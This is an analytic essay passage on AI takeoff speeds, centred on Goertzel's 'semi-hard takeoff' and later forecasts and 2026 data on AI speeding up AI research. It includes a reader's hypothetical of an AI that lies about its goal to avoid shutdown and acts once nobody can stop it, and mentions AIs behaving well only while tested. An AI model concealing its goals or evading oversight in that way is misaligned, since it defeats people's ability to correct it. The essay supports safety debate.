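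This is a serious objection, but the safe range in a nuclear pile is narrow because so few neutrons come out late. The slow part of AI progress could be much larger if it includes building chip factories and running experiments. The range of conditions that would produce a gradual takeoff also looks wider than Yudkowsky made it sound. One commenter on the blog post with his equation pointed out that *m* can take any value, so the equation doesn't separate a fast takeoff from a slow one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research group Forethought, identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes vertical. Vertical growth requires the time for one trip around the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero, which can't happen while each trip includes waiting for a factory.

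A takeoff that lasts years is coherent and doesn't require an unlikely coincidence. Goertzel's position is less clear about who ends up ahead. A few years is long enough for rivals to copy a discovery, and possibly for a small lead to become a large one, so his timescale alone isn't enough to tell whether Hanson or Yudkowsky is right about this.

### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel's disagreement with Yudkowsky's institute about the danger of AGI was partly personal. The institute had helped fund OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, in 2008. He had also been the institute's director of research, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. By 2010, people influenced by the institute were commenting on his blog that they hoped OpenCog would fail, because they thought it would kill everybody if it succeeded.

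Goertzel responded with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*. The Scary Idea is that building advanced AGI without a design that is provably not dangerous would very probably end the human race. Goertzel could not find a clear argument for this, so he assembled one from what he had heard and read. In his reconstruction, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. Human values are also complicated and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them. The argument adds that a hard takeoff is fairly likely at some level of intelligence, and that people could do little to stop it. It concludes that, after such a takeoff, an AGI that was not provably friendly at the start would probably not respect people's right to exist.

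Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but doubted the other claims. He noted that human values had changed many times, and they seemed robust to him. He thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely until an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress up to that point to be somewhat gradual. He doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, since nobody can turn "friendliness" into a precise goal and any AGI that runs on realistic hardware will be somewhat unpredictable. He recommended building early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying their ethics before deciding what to do next.

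Hanson's reply, *Goertzel on Friendly AI* (2010), agreed with part of this for different reasons. He was "pretty skeptical" that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month, and even more doubtful that a small, secretive team could make such a machine safe. But he thought that growth would likely speed up suddenly and that most future intelligence would likely be in machines. He also thought uncontrolled competition would inevitably give future creatures values different from ours. In that sense, he wrote, he did expect a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI.

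Hanson simply objected less to values changing over time. He thought it acceptable, if not ideal, for our descendants' values to differ from ours, as ours differ from our ancestors'. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he still thought it too early to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later.

In the 2012 dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, Goertzel said that the institute's staff kept returning to the point about random minds, which he considered irrelevant because nobody was proposing to build one. He wanted the institute to give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser replied that many people at the institute held the view, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him, and that he planned to write one.

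Goertzel and Muehlhauser disagreed more about goals. Muehlhauser held that an AI could be extremely capable and still have the goal of rearranging every molecule into the shape of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel thought such a goal was stupid, and suspected that a highly intelligent system that was free to learn from the world and revise its goals would be very unlikely to end up with it. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, which leaves him in the same position as the institute. An intuition that AI will be safe needs at least as much support as an intuition that it won't be.

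They also disagreed about the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AIs with very different goals would develop similar drives, including a drive to improve themselves. Goertzel thought the argument held only if separate AIs competed for resources, which he doubted would happen. Two years later, in *Semihard Takeoff*, he described companies and governments pushing to get as much as possible out of their AGIs, which sounds a lot like that kind of competition.

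### Bad people or bad goals?

In the 2014 post, Goertzel argued that the greatest risk comes while an AGI is around human level and still needs people's cooperation. He expected it to do some of what people want in return for what it wants, and some people want things that are very destructive to others. He wrote that everybody knows such people exist, but he called the idea that advanced AGIs would wipe out lesser minds "a wild speculation". He would trust a well-designed, self-improving AGI more than a government that owned the smartest near-human AGI.

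He is right that misuse needs fewer assumptions and could come earlier. But runaway AI could deserve more attention even if it is less likely, because it could be much worse. One reader suggested that research groups might worry more about it because people who use AGI to dominate others will probably leave somebody alive.

Another reader replied that the argument depended heavily on the words "well designed". Suppose developers accidentally build an AI that wants as many smiling faces as possible. While it is weak, it makes researchers smile by doing its tasks well. At about human level, it understands that they would shut it down if they knew its goal, so it lies about the goal and acts on it only once nobody can stop it.

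An AI could hide its real aims whether takeoff is fast or slow. A reply to Yudkowsky published by Econlib (2016) accepts that an AI might do this until it was nearly certain of victory, but sides with Hanson against a FOOM. A slower takeoff helps by giving people more time to test an AI, but it helps much less if the AI knows it is being tested and has a reason to behave.

Extra time is also useful only if people can act on what they learn. In Goertzel's scenario, removing the AGI becomes infeasible once it has settled into society at human level, before most of its growth in intelligence. Researchers might discover in the second year that its goals were wrong and be unable to do anything about it. His 2010 plan to study early AGIs and then decide what to do therefore fits badly with his 2014 account of the takeoff. Researchers would have to study the AI before it reached human level, when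 it may not yet be intelligent enough for the problem to appear.

Goertzel and Pitt accepted that nobody could guarantee a friendly AGI, and looked for ways to improve the odds. Goertzel's most ambitious idea was an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat smarter than people that would watch over humanity, prevent disasters with AGI and other technologies, and delay the Singularity until people understood it better. In a paper with Anna Salamon, Muehlhauser suggested that building one would probably require a way to keep an AI's goals stable while it radically changed itself, which is much of the original problem. Goertzel answered that a Nanny could be well above human level without being designed for radical self-modification. Muehlhauser expected it to try to improve itself anyway, to do its job better.

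The Nanny would also have to be stronger than every competing project. Its builders would need a lead that Hanson thinks nobody will get, and need it before a less careful group built something more powerful. A Nanny able to delay everyone else's research would also have much the same power as the worldwide anti-AI dictatorship in Goertzel's 2014 post. Hanson thought that trying to create a world government any time soon to control the values of future minds would be riskier than letting those values drift.

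## How was the idea received, and how does it look in 2026?

"Semi-hard takeoff" never became a standard term. The few authors other than Goertzel who have used it mostly summarise his 2014 post in a sentence or two. One summary circulating online puts his estimate at about five years, which fits his comparison with human history better than it fits his definition.

At around the same time, Brian Tomasik described a similar scenario in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, but called it a soft takeoff. He expected AI to change many parts of society together, in small steps. He was impressed by the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall's argument that an AI trying to become a superpower on its own would have to outpace a world economy of seven billion people, so it would do better to specialise and sell its services. Tomasik added that an AI could spread by becoming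 software that many people want to install, which is close to Goertzel's second route, in which organisations spread the AGI because it is useful. He also thought that a human-level AI with enough copies might take over without any FOOM.

Tomasik moved the rest of his discussion of hard and soft takeoffs to Wikipedia, where he thought more people would read it. That may be how a summary of Goertzel's scenario reached the technology site Next Big Future.

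Like Goertzel, the futurist Max More thought that human-level AIs would depend on people to get things done, but he expected slower change because the need for collaboration and organisation would keep the old rules in place for years. Goertzel's scenario requires institutions to be slow enough to prevent a takeoff in minutes, but eager enough to help complete one within a few years.

A wiki page with a similar-sounding title, *Soft-hard takeoff*, describes a different scenario. In it, people would see well in advance that AI was going to transform the world, but they might still not have time to experiment with ways of making it safe.

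### A few years by other names

Goertzel may not have needed a new term. In *Superintelligence*, published earlier in 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided takeoffs into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes, hours or days). A takeoff lasting a few years is moderate by this definition. *Semihard Takeoff* includes a diagram by Bostrom, but Goertzel doesn't mention the moderate category. Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff would give people time to use existing institutions but not to build new ones. In Goertzel's version, existing institutions are speeding up the takeoff.

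A takeoff lasting a few years counts as soft on LessWrong but may count as hard for Sotala and Yampolskiy, who surveyed proposals for dealing with AGI in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015). They adopted Bugaj and Goertzel's distinction between soft and hard takeoffs but raised the limit for a hard takeoff from months to "a few years or less", because even a few years might be too short for society to react. The match isn't exact, because their definition concerns an AGI taking effective control of the world, which could happen before or after it becomes massively superhuman.

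In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff by economic growth instead of choosing a number of years for it to last. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the recent rate, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring the fastest growth in history. Christiano argued that AI would visibly transform the economy before it became overwhelming. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that people would then have time to test AIs slightly below human level and get governments involved.

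Goertzel's scenario doesn't fit this definition neatly because he timed the AGI's intelligence and said nothing about world output. A three-year climb is also shorter than Christiano's four-year period. It could be part of a slow takeoff only if weaker AI had already sped up growth, or if the economy took a while to catch up with the AGI. Both are plausible if organisations everywhere adopt the AGI, but much less so in the Azerbaijan version. Azerbaijan produces less than a thousandth of world output, so its economy could grow a hundredfold without bringing the world total anywhere near doubling. If the AGI then used its new abilities everywhere at once, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, however many years the AGI had spent preparing.

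Tomasik doubted that duration was the most useful way to sort the scenarios. He thought it mattered more whether a few developers or society as a whole would control the outcome, a point on which Goertzel's two routes differ.

### Goertzel's later estimates

Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review that shares its title with Bostrom's book, agreed with Bostrom that the gap between human-level and radically superhuman AI would more likely be years than decades. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI in 2029 and a Singularity in 2045, but Goertzel expected the gap to be "significantly less than 16 years". This is consistent with his earlier estimate of a few years but is a much weaker claim.

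The review also weakens Goertzel's argument that somebody would notice. Bostrom had observed that many dangerous technologies require a build-up of hardware, whereas hackers might create an AI in their living rooms, and Goertzel called this a good point. An AGI created that way might have very few observers. Bostrom's point looks less persuasive in 2026, when the leading AI systems need enormous data centres.

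Goertzel gave a more detailed estimate in a debate with Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, apparently recorded in the first half of 2026. He still expected human-level AGI around 2029, with a range of 2027 to 2032. He expected it to become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months and "way superhuman" within another year or two, for a total of eighteen months to three years, though he thought it could go faster.

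Goertzel expected the first gains to come from software. A human-level AGI could rewrite its own code and the systems beneath it to use its existing hardware ten to a hundred times more efficiently. Modest changes to chip manufacturing might add roughly another factor of a hundred over the following year or two. Together, these gains would multiply efficiency by 1,000 to 10,000. At the slow end, efficiency would double about every 3.6 months, the rate an AGI would need to reach 1,000H in three years. But a thousandfold gain in efficiency might only let the owners run a thousand times as many copies of the same mind, without making any of them more intelligent.

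So his estimate moved slightly towards the short end of "a few years", but he explained it very differently. He no longer cited the observers and institutions he had in 2014, and his only reason for expecting the first stage to take six to twelve months instead of a week was that the AGI might be "a little tentative" about upgrading itself. He compared it to a person being careful about improving their own brain with a soldering iron.

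The AGI's caution is a weak brake because it works only if the AGI's owners let it be careful. Goertzel worried that American and Chinese AGIs might modify themselves ever faster to outdo each other. Owners under that pressure seem more likely to override the AGI's caution than to share it. By Goertzel's reasoning, the first stage might then take about a week, though the second would still have to wait for the chip factories.

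### Newer forecasts

Recent forecasters have mostly set aside labels like "semi-hard" and tried to estimate the time between milestones. Their milestones differ, so comparing their estimates takes some care.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. His best guess was that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. He then modelled how quickly investment and research would supply it, and his median estimate was about three years. Davidson's period ends roughly when Goertzel's begins, at human-level AI, so its similarity to Goertzel's few years is a coincidence.

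*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, overlaps more with Goertzel's idea. In the scenario, an AI company has a system in March 2027 that programs better than its best engineers, and superintelligence follows around the end of the year. The supporting forecast estimates how long each step would take people working without AI help, then divides that time by how much the AI speeds up progress in algorithms. It assumes a speed-up of 5 for the superhuman programmer, 25 for an AI that surpasses the best human researchers, and 250 for one that is far better still. The length of the takeoff depends almost entirely on these multipliers. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later, mainly because they expected less help from AI before that point. The revision mostly changed when a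 takeoff would start.

In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how fast AI would improve once it had fully automated AI research. They assumed that the amount of hardware stayed fixed, so every gain had to come from software. The result depends on how much automation speeds up research at first, how quickly improvements become harder to find, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They thought there was about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

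| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, *Semihard Takeoff* | Slightly below human level | "Massively superhuman" | A few years |
| Goertzel, debating Shapira | Human level | "Way superhuman" | 18 months to 3 years |
| Davidson, for Open Philanthropy | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | About 3 years (median) |
| *AI 2027* | AI programs better than the best engineers | Superintelligence | Under a year |
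| Davidson and Houlden | AI fully automates AI research | No fixed endpoint | Probably over 3 years' progress in under a year |

Goertzel expected AI sceptics to find his 2014 estimate too fast, but it looks rather slow beside *AI 2027*. Davidson and Houlden's estimate is harder to compare with his, because nobody has a reliable way to convert years of AI progress into multiples of H. Three or even ten years of progress at the recent pace might not take an AI from human level to 1,000H.

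### Checking the premises

Goertzel assumed that organisations would push hard to use AI once it could do useful work, and this is the easiest of his premises to check. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, tracked the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so part of the acceleration comes from Anthropic making up a larger share of the total. But customers plainly want the product, and Todd notes that their money pays for more computing power.

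Goertzel told Shapira that investors put large sums into a technology only after it has proved itself in practice, and that trillion-dollar companies were now doing so with AGI. This supports his 2014 premise, except that he expected early AGI to trigger the investment, and it began with systems he doesn't consider AGI. He thinks they still lack creativity and the ability to keep learning after training. On his view, organisations are building AI into their work before the takeoff has started, which would make AI even harder to remove later.

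Goertzel was right to expect that somebody would at least be watching AI development. OpenAI's October 2026 account of how it detects misaligned models describes routine monitoring of training and testing.

The most direct evidence about AI improving AI comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of their AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. By the first measure, Claude led an estimated 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most or all of a piece of work under human supervision. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

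This is a very steep rise, but the share of work Claude does doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. Suppose the 26 per cent once took 26 per cent of the time and Claude now does it instantly. If the rest went no faster, the whole would speed up by only about a third. The share also can't keep growing at this rate, since two more doublings would take it past 100 per cent. If the work left to people limits the overall pace, automating the last few per cent could speed up the work more than automating the first 26.

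Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the true speed-up could be larger. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, got a higher figure for individual researchers. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa put this increase into several standard economic models, and each implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful now that code takes so little effort to produce. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa.

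Staff surveys don't settle how much AI is accelerating AI R&D. In a May review of Anthropic's earlier risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample and framing of a staff survey, and cited its own research on how badly people judge this. METR later got much closer access. In November, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

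Public tests are easier to inspect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, in which an AI must reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. AI systems went from succeeding about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 to solving nearly everything fifteen months later. Reproducing research is a useful skill for a research assistant, but the essay accepts that such tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

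Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Growth sped up in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to models trained to reason step by step, so the new training method is at least as good an explanation as AI doing its own research.

### From faster research to a shorter takeoff

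Even an exact measure of how much AI helps researchers would not give the length of a takeoff, because progress also has to wait for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers' labour would have to speed up fivefold to double the pace of overall progress. The post says the required speed-up is around eightfold in the model by the group behind *AI 2027*. Anthropic's estimate implied something like fortyfold, which the post considers far too high.

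These differences matter a great deal over a whole takeoff. The table below is illustrative and does not come from any of these forecasters. It assumes that the same relationship holds at every scale, that AI labour is a thousand times as fast from the start, and that the takeoff would last thirty years at the present pace.

| Labour speed-up that doubles progress | Speed-up of progress from thousandfold labour | Length of the climb |
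|---|---|---|
| 5 times | About 20 times | About 18 months |
| 8 times | 10 times | 3 years |
| 40 times | Under 4 times | About 8 years |

All three results are close to Goertzel's estimate, but only because they assume thirty years of work, an arbitrary figure. If the climb required three years of work, it would take between two and ten months. If it required three hundred, even the fastest case would take fifteen years. The measurements from 2026 help with the first column but give almost no information about how much work the climb requires.

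They also come from a period in which people still direct the research. The Decoder reports three futures that Anthropic has sketched. Progress might stall for lack of chips or energy, AI might make people vastly more productive while they keep control of its direction, or AI might take over its own improvement completely. Anthropic saw itself on the second path, where human review of code had already become the new bottleneck. This path most closely matches the takeoff Goertzel described in 2014, in which people remain part of the process and slow it down. It would no longer match if the company found a safe way, or just a less expensive one, to do without the reviewers.

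The companies could also slow down deliberately, as Goertzel and Pitt recommended for early AGIs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for developers to coordinate the pace of their work, and Anthropic expects its figures to change if they do. The companies would have to keep any such agreement despite the commercial pressure shown by Todd's revenue figures.
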